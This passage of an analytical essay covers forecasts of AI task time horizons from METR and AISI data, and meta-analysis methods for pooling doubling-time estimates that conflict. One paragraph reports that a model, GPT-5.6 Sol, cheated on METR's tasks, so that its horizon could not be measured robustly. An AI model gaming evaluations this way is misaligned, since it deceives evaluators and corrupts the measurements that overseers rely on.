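Moss's linear and quadratic curves give mean dates for the 125-year horizon that are 31 months apart, and their intervals correspond to standard deviations of about 7 and 11 months. If each curve has a probability of one half, the combined standard deviation is about 18 months, and almost three quarters of the variance comes from the gap between the curves. The combined 95% interval runs from about autumn 2028 to summer 2033, which is twice as wide as the linear curve's interval.

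The result depends heavily on the probability assigned to each curve. With 80% on the linear curve, the mean date is January 2032, and with 80% on the quadratic curve it is June 2030. Since the curves fit past results about equally well, those results give little reason to prefer one set of probabilities to another. The probabilities have to come mostly from prior judgment, for example about whether AI will speed up AI research or whether companies can keep buying more computing power. Moss gives the example of a hypothetical person who believes growth is accelerating and splits the probability equally between the quadratic curve and the power law. The two means average to March 2030, more than two years before the linear curve's date, because this person excluded the linear curve.

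Allowing for saturating growth affects the interval even more. A 95% interval ends at the date by which there is a 97.5% probability that the event has happened. If the analyst gives more than 2.5% probability to a curve that never reaches 125 years, no such date exists and the interval has no upper end. Reporting the probability of reaching the threshold by a given year is then clearer.

### Revised trends at AISI and METR

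AISI estimated the doubling time for cybersecurity tasks at 8 months in November 2025, then cut the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later performed well above both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. It later described them as among the largest jumps in cyber ability since its testing began.

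To check whether the February estimate depended on any single model, AISI refitted the line with each model left out in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, a range of 0.9 months, compared with the 3.3-month revision between November and February. These doubling times correspond to growth of 5.3-fold to 7.6-fold per year, while the November estimate corresponds to 2.8-fold.

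Leaving out models one at a time measures how much each existing point affects the fitted trend, but it is a poor guide to how much the next model could change it. A new model always lies at the end of the period, where a point has the most influence on the slope. As an invented example, suppose six models came out three months apart and their horizons lie exactly on a trend that doubles every 4.7 months. Leaving out any one of them doesn't change the fitted doubling time, so the range of estimates has zero width. If a seventh model arrives three months later with four times the horizon the trend implies, the fitted doubling time drops to 3.5 months.

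AISI could not measure the size of the jump well. Its suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest is 12 hours. Even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. Near-perfect results show that a horizon is at least a certain length but barely limit how long it could be. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate horizons.

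METR had a similar problem. By May 2026 it was warning readers that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. In June it could not produce a robust horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the horizon as about 11 hours if cheating runs count as failures, 71 hours if they are excluded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The lowest and highest figures are 4.6 doublings apart, so at four months per doubling, the choice of scoring rule shifts the estimate by about a year and a half of progress.

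According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's latest update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Growth remained exponential for some abilities that METR can check automatically, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgment. METR asked the models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Both the tasks and the models had therefore changed before Faisal gave 3.6 months as the current doubling time.

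The pace may also have changed again. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic. RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), but cautions that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. If the estimate is right, a line fitted to all models since 2024 averages a slower period with a faster one and understates the current pace.

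### Forecasts and outcomes

On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. At the time, the best model had a horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours by December, and she raised that a little because growth might have sped up.

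Extending METR's trend since 2024, measured on the tasks then in use, from the same model gives about 60 hours. So her median was much closer to the slow trend, and even her 80th percentile was below the fast one.

Cotra withdrew the forecast on March 5. Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks after the model she had started from, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. She did not trust that figure because its interval was very wide, but she noted that the model had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours in at least one attempt. She now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year, two and a half times the 80th percentile of the forecast she had made less than two months earlier. METR's old suite could not show whether this guess was right, because it could not reliably measure horizons of either 24 or 100 hours.

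In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed his 2025 forecasts and found a similar mistake. He had not known whether the faster growth since 2024 would continue or return to the earlier pace, so he often placed his forecast halfway between, but growth stayed on the faster trend. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year early.

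The halfway method caused only part of the error. Todd says he also underrated how quickly a low test score can rise under steady progress, where going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. His forecast for METR's 80% horizon did better. He expected about 6 hours by the end of 2026, with a range from 5 to 9, and in October that seemed on track. Most other forecasters on the same panel had expected 3 hours, which models reached in April.

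Splitting the difference is also ambiguous, because the result depends on which quantity is averaged. With a doubling time of 7 months, the horizon grows 11-fold over two years; with 3.5 months, it grows 116-fold. Averaging the doubling times gives 24-fold growth, averaging the monthly rates gives 35-fold, and averaging the final horizons gives 63-fold. If the pace either returns to the old trend or stays on the new one, none of these averages is a likely outcome. A forecast that assigns probabilities to both trends would include the 116-fold case, which a narrow range around the midpoint omits.

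The scenario *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, made the opposite error. It described progress speeding up as AI takes over AI research. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's predictions with what happened and estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised the estimate to about 75%. The errors varied widely between predictions. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On the programming test SWE-bench Verified, the scenario predicted that scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%.

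Even this grade depends on how the graders combined their results. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. For the time horizon, the same measurements can show that the forecast was almost exactly right or much too fast, depending on which curve they are compared with. Growth was at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's forecasting model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve originally published, which contained an error.

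### The case for simple extrapolation

Forecasters who expected a slowdown have done no better so far. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post subtitled *Now 10x/Year*, put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months. It considered a slowdown most likely in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer expand reinforcement learning so quickly. Ten months later the doubling time was still about 3.6 months. A slowdown could still come in 2027, and a line fitted to several years of models would show a recent one only gradually. But extending the trend since 2024 would have come closer than Cotra's first forecast, Todd's midpoints or the simple S-curve.

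A fitted exponential also has few parameters to get wrong. METR found that it described the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve. Under an assumption of exponential growth, Moss's more elaborate model gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval from 3.7 to 5.1, close to METR's own estimate. Because he used METR's data, this agreement supports the method of calculation but adds no independent evidence about the pace.

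Errors that multiply every horizon by the same factor do not affect the slope. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a systematic error in human task times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, but neither changed the doubling time much. If all horizons are too high by a factor of F, the trend will reach any threshold log₂ F doubling times later than estimated. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at Moss's pace.

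The same arithmetic limits how much a larger dispute changes the dates. Moss argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because hard tasks of a given length pull the average success rate down more than easy ones raise it. METR's staff replied that its method already reflects most of that variation in difficulty, and Moss withdrew part of his explanation. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons twice as long as METR's. In Moss's tables, switching between the two definitions of 80% success changes the dates by 10 to 20 months, while switching between his linear and quadratic curves changes the 125-year date by 31 months.

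Extrapolation is safer over short distances. Moss's three growing curves give mean dates for a one-month horizon that are within ten months of each other. Over a year or two, the start of the fitting period probably matters more than the choice of curve, and a forecaster can show its effect by giving results for several start dates. Over longer distances the curves diverge, and the choice between them depends on arguments about what causes progress.

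A correct forecast of the horizon can also mislead people about how useful AI is at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated METR horizons with the length of tasks that AI handled inside two companies. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the extrapolation, so the two differed in growth rate as well as length.

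Cotra raises a different doubt about very long horizons. People can't easily split up a one-hour debugging task, but a team can divide a project of several months into parts and work on them at the same time. If AIs can do the same, a model that reliably completes two-week tasks might manage projects of almost any length. The measured horizon would then rise sharply without a matching jump in ability, and an exponential fitted to tasks of a few hours would not predict the rise.

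## Disagreement between sources and the prediction interval

Published doubling times often differ by more than their stated errors can explain. They may still all be accurate, because AI can improve faster at one kind of task than at another. Inverse-variance weighting, however, assumes that they are all estimates of a single true doubling time.

In *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009) consider that assumption reasonable for flawless studies of one physical constant, but seldom in medicine or the social sciences. An analyst who rejects it can treat the sources as unrelated and not pool them, or try to explain their differences by known features of the sources. The analyst can also use random-effects pooling, which assumes that the true values are different but similar, and estimates their spread.

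### The random-effects model

In this model, each source i measures its own true value, θᵢ. The estimate xᵢ differs from it by a random error eᵢ, and θᵢ differs from the overall average μ by an amount uᵢ:

xᵢ = θᵢ + eᵢ, where eᵢ has variance sᵢ²

θᵢ = μ + uᵢ, where uᵢ has variance τ²

Both eᵢ and uᵢ usually have normal distributions. The between-source variance τ² describes real differences, such as those between coding and driving. Its square root, τ, has the same units as the estimates. If μ is 5 months and τ is 1 month, about two thirds of domains have true doubling times between 4 and 6 months. Adding tasks to a test reduces sᵢ but doesn't change τ.

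### Q and I squared

Cochran's Q measures how far the estimates lie from their pooled mean x̄, relative to their stated errors:

Q = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)²

The weights are the original ones, 1/sᵢ². If all k sources measure the same quantity and their stated errors are right, Q follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, so its average is k − 1.

In the invented example, five sources put the doubling time at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 months, and the pooled mean is 4.50 months. Sources A to E contribute 8.97, 2.75, 1.01, 9.03 and 12.27 to Q, for a total of 34.0. If the sources shared one true value, the expected value of Q would be 4, and a Q this large would occur less than one time in a million.

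Q cannot show why the sources disagree. Their true values may differ, or their researchers may have understated the standard errors. In the second case, some analysts multiply all the standard errors by a common factor, the Birge ratio. A small Q is also weak evidence of agreement when there are few sources. If every standard error in the example were twice as large, Q would be 8.5, and chance would produce a Q at least that large about 7% of the time. The sources would then pass as consistent by the usual 5% standard, even though their estimates would still range from 3 to 8 months. Higgins and his colleagues advise against testing for heterogeneity, since some is nearly always present, and prefer to measure how much there is.

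I² converts Q into a percentage:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

Analysts set I² to zero if the formula gives a negative value. Here it is 30.0 / 34.0, or 88%, so real differences account for about that share of the variation among the estimates, and stated errors account for the rest. Halving every standard error would raise I² to 97%, and doubling every one would lower it to 53%, without any change in the five estimates, so I² does not measure the size of the disagreement. τ measures how far apart the domains are, in months.

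### Estimating tau and the new average

When true values differ, the expected value of Q exceeds k − 1 by an amount proportional to τ². DerSimonian and Laird's estimate comes from solving for τ²:

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ² / Σwᵢ)

In the example, the denominator is 24.11 − 172.46 / 24.11 = 16.96, so τ² is 30.03 / 16.96 = 1.77 and τ is 1.33 months. Again, a negative τ² counts as zero.

The analyst then adds τ² to each source's own variance and recalculates the weights:

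wᵢ* = 1 / (sᵢ² + τ²)

| Source | Estimate | Standard error | Original share of weight | Random-effects weight | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.5 | 16.6% | 0.495 | 20.8% |
| B | 4 | 0.3 | 46.1% | 0.537 | 22.6% |
| C | 5 | 0.5 | 16.6% | 0.495 | 20.8% |
| D | 6 | 0.5 | 16.6% | 0.495 | 20.8% |
| E | 8 | 1.0 | 4.1% | 0.361 | 15.1% |

The weights add up to 2.383. The new mean is 5.02 months, its standard error is 1 / √2.383 = 0.65, and the 95% interval runs from 3.8 to 6.3 months, about three times as wide as the original 4.1 to 4.9.

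Source B loses half of its influence because a precise measurement of one domain reveals little about the others. Even with no error, B would get only 23.4% of the weight. This limit also protects the average against a source that overstates its precision. However, a small, careless study counts for almost as much as a large, careful one. When τ is much larger than all the stated errors, the method weights every source almost equally.

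### The Hartung-Knapp correction

The interval from 3.8 to 6.3 treats τ as exactly known, although it comes from only five estimates. The Hartung-Knapp correction, which Sidik and Jonkman proposed independently, changes the interval in two ways. It rescales the standard error according to how widely the estimates scatter around the new mean, and it replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom:

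q = Σ wᵢ*(xᵢ − μ)² / (k − 1)

interval = μ ± t × √q × SE

Here μ and SE are the random-effects mean and its standard error. If the estimated τ accounts for all the scatter, q is close to 1. In the example, q is 1.56, which raises the standard error from 0.65 to 0.81. With 4 degrees of freedom, t is 2.78, so the interval is 5.02 ± 2.25, or 2.8 to 7.3 months.

IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014), in *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward*, tested the correction on simulated trials of treatments that had no effect on average. A 95% interval should wrongly exclude zero in 5% of such cases. With five trials whose true effects varied, the uncorrected intervals excluded zero in 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the mix of trial sizes, and the corrected ones in 5% to 10%. They also applied the correction to 689 published medical meta-analyses, and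 79 of the 315 that had been statistically significant no longer were.

They still recommend extra caution with five or fewer sources of very unequal size. The invented example fits that description, because source B originally had eleven times the weight of source E.

The correction can occasionally narrow an interval, when a few estimates happen to lie close together and q falls below 1. *Utilizing subgroup information in random-effects meta-analysis of few studies* (2025) describes the common safeguard of replacing q with 1 whenever q is below 1.

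### The prediction interval

An interval for the mean can be narrow even when the sources disagree strongly. Higgins and his colleagues illustrate this with eight real trials of a treatment for critically ill patients, which showed no sign of heterogeneity, and 80 invented trials with widely scattered results. They chose the invented numbers so that both sets had the same random-effects mean and standard error. From the first set, a doctor could expect much the same effect everywhere, but from the second, anything from large benefit to large harm.

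They therefore proposed reporting a prediction interval, a range for the true value in one new study:

μ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

The τ² term covers how far a new true value may lie from the average, and SE² covers the uncertainty about the average. The multiplier t has k − 2 degrees of freedom, which Higgins and his colleagues chose as a compromise. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls this choice an ad hoc way to allow for uncertainty in τ².

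For the five sources, √(1.77 + 0.42) is 1.48, and t with 3 degrees of freedom is 3.18. The prediction interval is 5.02 ± 4.71, or 0.3 to 9.7 months. That is about twelve times as wide as the interval from inverse-variance weighting.

*Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with seven trials of an antidepressant. Patients who took the drug improved by an average of 3.57 points more on a depression scale than those who took a placebo, with a 95% interval from 2.17 to 4.97. I² was 65%. The paper's widest prediction interval for these trials ran from a benefit of 8.1 points to a harm of 0.9. So the drug clearly works on average, but it may do nothing in some groups of patients similar to those in the trials.

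### The average domain, the next domain and a known domain

Readers who want to know how fast AI is improving on average across many kinds of task should use the Hartung-Knapp interval for the mean, which is 2.8 to 7.3 months. For a particular task that nobody has measured, they should use the prediction interval.

With hundreds of domains, the interval for the mean would shrink almost to a point. If τ stayed at 1.33 months, the prediction interval would shrink only to about 5.0 ± 2.6 months, because measuring more domains does not make them more alike. A reader who uses the interval for the mean to predict the next domain therefore understates the uncertainty more as the number of domains grows.

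A prediction interval for the true doubling time is narrower than one for the next published estimate, because that estimate will contain its own measurement error. To calculate the wider interval, the analyst adds the variance of that error inside the square root.

People often care about a domain that somebody has already measured. For these, the random-effects model combines the domain's own estimate with the overall mean:

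estimate for domain i = (τ²xᵢ + sᵢ²μ) / (τ² + sᵢ²)

This moves source E's 8 months to 6.9, because E has a large error and the other domains suggest that 8 is high. Source B's estimate barely moves, from 4 to 4.05. A company that works only in E's domain should plan with 6.9 months rather than the average of 5.0.

### Why a few sources say little about tau

The five sources leave τ very uncertain. A standard method is to try different values of τ, recalculate Q with the new weights each time, and keep the values for which the result would not be surprising. This gives a 95% interval for τ of about 0.9 to 5.5 months. The estimate of τ also depends on the formula used. The Paule-Mandel method, another common choice, sets τ² so that q is exactly 1 and gives a τ of 1.76 months instead of 1.33. The prediction interval would then run from −1.1 to 11.3 months.

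This problem is common in medicine too. Noma and Schwarzer (2026), in *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation*, analysed six trials of iron therapy for heart failure. The usual estimate of τ² was 0.001, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.285. The prediction formula uses only the single estimate, so its range is too narrow whenever that estimate is too low. In their simulations with five studies, the coverage of conventional 95% prediction intervals was well below 95%. *pimeta* (2021), a paper on software for calculating these intervals, reports that the formula of Higgins and his colleagues was accurate in simulations with more than 25 studies and moderate to high heterogeneity. No review of AI doubling times covers close to 25 independent domains.

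Noma and Schwarzer's remedy carries the uncertainty about τ through the whole calculation. A computer draws a value of τ² compatible with the observed Q, then a mean plausible given that τ², and then a true value for a new study. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the simulated true values form the prediction interval. For the iron trials, this widened the prediction interval for the risk ratio from 0.58–1.14 to 0.49–1.20, where a ratio below 1 means the treatment helps.

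A Bayesian analysis also allows for uncertainty in τ, but it needs a prior for τ, and with few sources the prior can affect the answer a good deal. Even with 14 psychological studies, Higgins and his colleagues got a prediction interval from −0.12 to 0.84 with one prior and from −0.01 to 0.73 with another.

Even a method with the right coverage on average can be far off in a single case. Mátrai and his colleagues simulated meta-analyses of five studies with high heterogeneity, using a method whose 95% intervals contained 95% of new true values on average. In about 60% of the simulations the interval covered more than 99% of possible values, and in a few it covered only 20% to 60%. An analyst with five sources can't tell whether their interval covers too much or too little.

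### Using logarithms

A prediction interval that starts at a doubling time of 0.3 months is absurd, because the time horizon would then grow about a trillion-fold in a year. The negative limit from the Paule-Mandel estimate would mean that horizons were shrinking. The model produces these values because it puts a symmetrical normal distribution on the doubling time, which cannot be negative while horizons are growing.

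Analysts usually avoid this by pooling the logarithms and converting the results back, as Noma and Schwarzer do with risk ratios. The standard error of ln x is approximately s / x, so source A's error of 0.5 months on an estimate of 3 becomes 0.167. On the logarithmic scale, the five sources have a Q of 37.2, an I² of 89% and a τ of 0.29. This τ means a typical domain differs from the average by a factor of about 1.34.

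| 95% interval | In months | Using logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-variance weighting | 4.1 to 4.9 | 4.6 to 5.4 |
| Random-effects mean | 3.8 to 6.3 | 3.8 to 6.5 |
| Random-effects mean, Hartung-Knapp | 2.8 to 7.3 | 3.2 to 7.8 |
| Prediction interval | 0.3 to 9.7 | 1.8 to 13.9 |

The random-effects mean hardly changes, but the prediction interval now has a believable lower end and a higher upper end. It still runs from less than twofold to about 100-fold growth in a year, which is appropriately wide because five conflicting sources provide little information about a sixth domain.

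Averaging logarithms also gives the same result whether we use doubling times or growth rates. If one domain doubles every 3 months and another every 12, the average doubling time is 6 months either way.

### METR's comparison of domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. The doubling times varied widely:

| Domain | Doubling time |
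|---|---|
| Science questions, maths contests and programming | About 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its visual interface | Similar |
| Tesla's driver-assistance software | About 20 months |

METR's own software tasks, with a doubling time of about 4 months since 2024, were in the middle of the domains compared. Growth was at least roughly exponential in every domain. But a doubling time of 3 months, roughly the figure for a high-school maths contest, means 16-fold growth in a year, while 20 months means only 1.5-fold.

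These figures should not go into a random-effects formula, because METR does not give usable standard errors for them and the uncertainty is probably large. For many benchmarks only an overall score was available, so METR assumed that success fell with task length at the same rate as on its own tasks. Many also had no measured human times. For one set of maths problems, Kwa timed himself on 28 questions. For a programming benchmark, he estimated 8 minutes for easy problems, 20 for medium and 40 for hard, based on his rough memory of how long such problems took him when he was preparing for job interviews.

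The driving figure comes from a different method. METR took the average distance between the points where drivers had to take over, as recorded by drivers and tracking apps, and converted it into time using assumed speeds. METR warns that people may switch the system on only in conditions it can handle, and that Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla. The 20 months therefore describe Tesla's system and may not be typical of self-driving.

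Without standard errors, nobody can tell how much of the spread in the nine estimates comes from real differences and how much from measurement error. Using the whole spread as τ would therefore overstate the real differences.

A cruder calculation does not use standard errors. If nothing distinguishes a tenth domain in advance from the nine already measured, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all ten. It then has a 20% chance of being the fastest or the slowest, so the full range of the nine estimates is an 80% prediction interval for the next estimate. Even 80% is optimistic, because the nine benchmarks include several on mathematics, several on programming and two on computer use, so they cover fewer than nine separate domains.

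Later estimates for cybersecurity fall inside the range for reasoning and programming. In *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, which he calls a rough research note, Peters (2025) applied METR's method to five cybersecurity benchmarks and got a doubling time of about 5 months. This falls between AISI's February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months and the 5.7 months from Lyptus, whose study used 291 tasks and the help of ten security professionals, according to The Decoder. The agreement is mildly reassuring about extending software trends to nearby fields, but it is a weak test of predictions for distant ones, because cybersecurity work is largely programming and METR's own suite includes some cybersecurity tasks.

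The three cybersecurity figures are no easier to pool. Lyptus measured horizons at 50% success and AISI at 80%, and the range AISI got by leaving out one model at a time is not a standard error.

Domains differ far more in the length of tasks that AI can do than in how fast that length is growing. For example, horizons for visual computer use were much shorter than those for software but were growing at about the same rate. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Pooling growth rates is therefore easier to defend than pooling horizons.

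### Does an average over unlike tasks mean anything?

A sceptic can object that an average across coding, driving and chess describes nothing real. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, gives an example from its co-founder Tamay Besiroglu. Measured by chess, AI systems of the early 1990s would already have had time horizons of hours or days. People would have learned nothing useful about what computers could then do by averaging that result with results for other tasks.

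The choice of domains makes this worse. In a random-effects model, μ is the average of a larger population of domains, and the benchmarks stand in for that population. But people build benchmarks where tests are cheap to run and easy to score, and METR notes that such tasks are also easier to train AI on. METR's nine benchmarks test almost none of the skills required for management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States. The average could also change just because someone published two more maths tests.

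*A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* gives the usual reply that refusing to pool does not remove the differences. A reader faced with nine conflicting numbers will still form an overall impression, perhaps more subjectively than with a formula. Random-effects pooling at least makes the judgement explicit and, with a prediction interval, reports the disagreement along with the average.

Higgins and his colleagues add that, in a Bayesian analysis, the model requires only that the sources be exchangeable, not that they be drawn at random from a population. Sources are exchangeable if the analyst expects their true values to differ but has no reason beforehand to expect any particular one to be higher than another.

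This defence works for a set of similar programming benchmarks but is much weaker for METR's nine benchmarks. Many people would have guessed beforehand that driving, which involves physical equipment and safety limits, would improve more slowly than contest maths. When an analyst can make such a guess, the sources are not exchangeable, and the model should include the reason for the guess.

The objection is also much weaker if the analyst first decides what the average is for. An employer could weight each domain by its share of the firm's work, regardless of how precise the estimate is. If 60% of the work were in source E's domain and 10% in each of the others, the weighted average would be 6.6 months, with a 95% interval from 5.4 to 7.8. This average has a clear meaning for that employer and can be calculated without τ, but it does not help with domains that nobody has measured.

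### Explaining the differences

Meta-regression adds a known feature of the sources, zᵢ, to the random-effects model:

xᵢ = a + b × zᵢ + uᵢ + eᵢ

The coefficient b measures how much the doubling time changes with the feature z, and τ² now covers only the differences that z doesn't explain. For AI trends, z could be the success rate, the token limit, the first year of data, or whether a computer can check the answers.

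Suppose sources A, B and C in the invented example tested programming (z = 0), while D and E tested tasks that need vision (z = 1). The average doubling times are then 4.0 months for programming and 6.7 for vision, and τ falls from 1.33 to 0.81 months. The prediction interval is 0.9 to 7.1 months for a new programming domain and 3.2 to 10.2 months for a new vision domain. These intervals are more useful than a single interval of 0.3 to 9.7 months because they apply to the kind of task the reader has in mind.

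Five sources are still too few to support this explanation. The difference between the two groups is 2.7 months, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 5.7, so it could be zero. There are also 15 ways to divide five sources into two groups, so an analyst who sees the results first can always find a division that appears to explain much of the disagreement. Analysts should therefore choose the feature that defines the groups before they see the results.

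Regression is better than a plain average when there are many sources and a plausible reason they differ. Finer-grained data would help more than a more elaborate formula. METR's list of follow-up work includes getting results for individual tasks on several of the benchmarks. An analyst could then fit one model to all the tasks and estimate the effect of task type directly, instead of comparing nine summary figures.

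Regression can also correct for flaws in the sources, unlike random-effects pooling. Higgins and his colleagues split each source's value into a true effect and a bias. The ordinary model doesn't separate the two, so τ² includes differences in bias as well as real differences, and μ includes the average bias. A low token limit, for example, can cause bias. A regression can estimate the result without that limit, but only if some of the sources don't have it.

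### When not to pool

Pooling is a poor choice if the sources lack usable standard errors, as in METR's comparison. It also adds little with two or three sources, because τ can barely be estimated from so few. Listing the estimates, with the tasks, dates and success rates they refer to, gives readers more information than a prediction interval so wide that it excludes almost nothing.

The average can also be far from the value in every domain. If the doubling time is 3 months in half of all domains and 20 months in the other half, the average on a logarithmic scale is about 8 months. Mátrai and his colleagues found that prediction intervals kept much the same average coverage when the true values formed two clusters, so the interval may still be usable. The mean is misleading in this case, and an analyst who sees two clusters should report them separately.

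Some decisions depend on an extreme instead of an average. METR points out that the date when AI could automate AI research, or the whole economy, probably depends on the slowest domains, because those require the last skills that AI acquires. Progress in driving is irrelevant to a government worried about cyberattacks, and averaging it with progress in hacking would understate how fast the threat is growing.

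## Scaling up stated errors and weighting sources equally

In random-effects pooling, the analyst accepts the stated errors and attributes any further disagreement to real differences between domains. Physicists more often assume that all the sources measure one quantity and that any further disagreement arises because the stated errors are too small, so they keep the pooled mean and enlarge its error. An analyst who trusts the stated errors even less can ignore them and weight every source equally.

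### The Birge ratio

*Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2019) reports that the American physicist Raymond Birge began the systematic adjustment of the fundamental physical constants in 1929. In 1932 he published a way to combine measurements that disagree by more than their errors allow.

Suppose each source's real standard error is R times the stated one, with the same R for all. Cochran's Q, the sum of squared deviations from the pooled mean in units of stated error, is then R² times too large. Dividing it by R² should give its usual average of k − 1, where k is the number of sources. Setting Q / R² equal to k − 1 gives the Birge ratio:

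R = √(Q / (k − 1))

The five invented doubling times of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 months have a Q of 34.0, so R is √(34.0 / 4), or 2.92. Multiplying each standard error by R changes its weight to 1 / (R²sᵢ²). R² cancels in the weighted mean, which stays at 4.50 months, but the pooled standard error grows from 0.204 to 0.594 months. The 95% interval is then 3.3 to 5.7 months.

With this correction, only the relative sizes of the stated errors matter. If all five stated errors were half as large, R would double and the interval would not change.

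Five sources give only a rough estimate of R. If the errors are normally distributed, the 95% interval for R runs from 1.7 to 8.4. As in the Hartung-Knapp correction, the analyst can allow for this uncertainty by using the t multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96, which widens the interval for the combined estimate to 2.8–6.1 months.

A ratio of 2.9 is high, but similar ratios occur in physics. *Model selection in the average of inconsistent data* (2020) reports 2.31 for 17 measurements of the Planck constant, and *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (2019) reports 3.6 for 16 measurements of the strength of gravity.

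### The Particle Data Group's rules

The same ratio appears as the scale factor S in the Particle Data Group's *Review of Particle Physics* (2024), a reference work that averages measurements of particle masses, lifetimes and other properties. If S is 1 or less, the group leaves the error of the average unchanged. If S is moderately above 1, it multiplies the error by S. If S is very large, it may publish no average, or replace the calculated error with an educated guess.

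When two sources state equal errors but disagree strongly, the scaled error is half the distance between their estimates, regardless of the size of the stated errors. In the example, sources A and D, at 3 and 6 months, would give 4.5 ± 1.5 months.

Imprecise sources can distort S, because they barely affect the mean but may add a lot to Q. The group therefore calculates S without any source whose error exceeds 3√k times the pooled error. In the example this cutoff is 1.37 months, so all five sources are included. *Systematic treatment of hypernuclear data and application to the hypertriton* (2022) applies stricter rules. It drops sources with less than 2% of the weight, or less than 5% if their contribution to Q is unusually large. Under its rules, an average is unreliable when S exceeds 2.

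These stricter rules would exclude source E, because it has 4% of the weight and contributes 36% of Q. The remaining four sources have an S of 2.7, so their average would still count as unreliable. Dropping E also makes less sense for AI than for physics. Physicists can discard a rough old measurement of a constant once they have better ones, but a noisy AI source may be the only evidence about its domain.

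The Particle Data Group publishes S to warn readers that the sources conflict, and *88Sr Reference Data* (2025), a compilation of measurements on strontium atoms, does the same with the Birge ratio. AI analysts could report S too, with no extra work. "4.5 ± 0.6 months, S = 2.9" is much more informative than "4.5 ± 0.6 months" alone.

### Weighted least squares

Regression software applies the Birge correction automatically when an analyst fits a constant to the estimates with weights of 1/sᵢ². It estimates the leftover variance as Q / (k − 1), which is R², and scales the standard error by R. *Better than Random* (Stanley and Doucouliagos, 2013) calls this unrestricted weighted least squares, because inverse-variance weighting restricts the factor to 1, and recommends it for meta-analysis in place of random effects.

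Unlike the Particle Data Group, they let the factor fall below 1, so the interval narrows when sources agree unusually well. If all five sources in the example reported exactly 4.5 months, the interval would have zero width.

The statisticians Thompson and Sharp objected in 1999 that multiplying every study's variance by a constant "has little intuitive appeal". Stanley and Doucouliagos accept that the assumption may be wrong, but argue that the method works anyway. They simulated sets of 20 or 80 studies with real differences between them, as the random-effects model assumes, and found that weighted least squares and random effects gave comparable intervals. When the simulated journals favoured statistically significant results, weighted least squares was less biased.

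In *Unrestricted weighted least squares represent medical research better than random effects*, Stanley, Ioannidis and colleagues (2023) then compared the methods on 67,308 medical meta-analyses. Weighted least squares usually scored better on two standard measures that reward a model for fitting the data and penalise it for complexity.

*Is UWLS Really Better for Medical Research?* (Hong and Reed, 2026) showed that these scores are a poor guide when meta-analyses contain so few studies (the median was five). Hong and Reed simulated 108,000 meta-analyses of 3, 5 or 10 studies. Even when the random-effects model generated the data, the scores picked it less than 10% of the time. Across all simulations, 95% intervals from random effects contained the true mean 93.4% of the time, compared with 85.6% for weighted least squares.

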